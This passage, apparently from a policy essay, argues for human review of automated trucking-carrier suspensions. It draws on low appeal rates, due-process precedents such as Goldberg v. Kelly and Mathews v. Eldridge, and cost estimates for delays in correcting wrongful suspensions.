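Many people do not appeal automated decisions, even when they have the right to. In its full review, Michigan re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and the agency reversed about 70 percent of them. The people accused could have appealed while those findings stood, but some may never have seen the notice.

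Suppose software wrongly suspends 100 carriers. If 30 of them appeal and 80 percent of those win, appeals correct 24 of the errors. A reviewer who catches only half of the errors corrects 50 before the carriers lose any business. For appeals to correct as many, at least 63 carriers would have to appeal.

US constitutional law takes account of how long people can wait for a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government stopped someone's welfare payments, because a person with no other income might be unable to live while challenging the decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. By this reasoning, a trucking company with savings could be expected to wait longer than a family on food assistance, though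 a company with five trucks and loans to repay may not be able to wait long either.

The agency could offer a hearing before each suspension without having an official approve every one. Its software could propose a suspension and wait 15 days. Any carrier that objected would get a decision from an official before the suspension took effect, and officials would not have to read the other files. This protects carriers that respond, and for the rest, an official could check that the notice arrived and that the evidence supports the suspension.

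When a carrier's trucks have failing brakes, waiting is dangerous and the agency may have good reason to suspend first, but an official could review the suspension within a day. If the company has five trucks that each earn $1,000 a day, a wrongful suspension costs it $5,000 if an official corrects it after one day and $150,000 if the correction takes 30 days. M-25-21 requires only that the review be "timely", so FMCSA would have to set the deadline itself.
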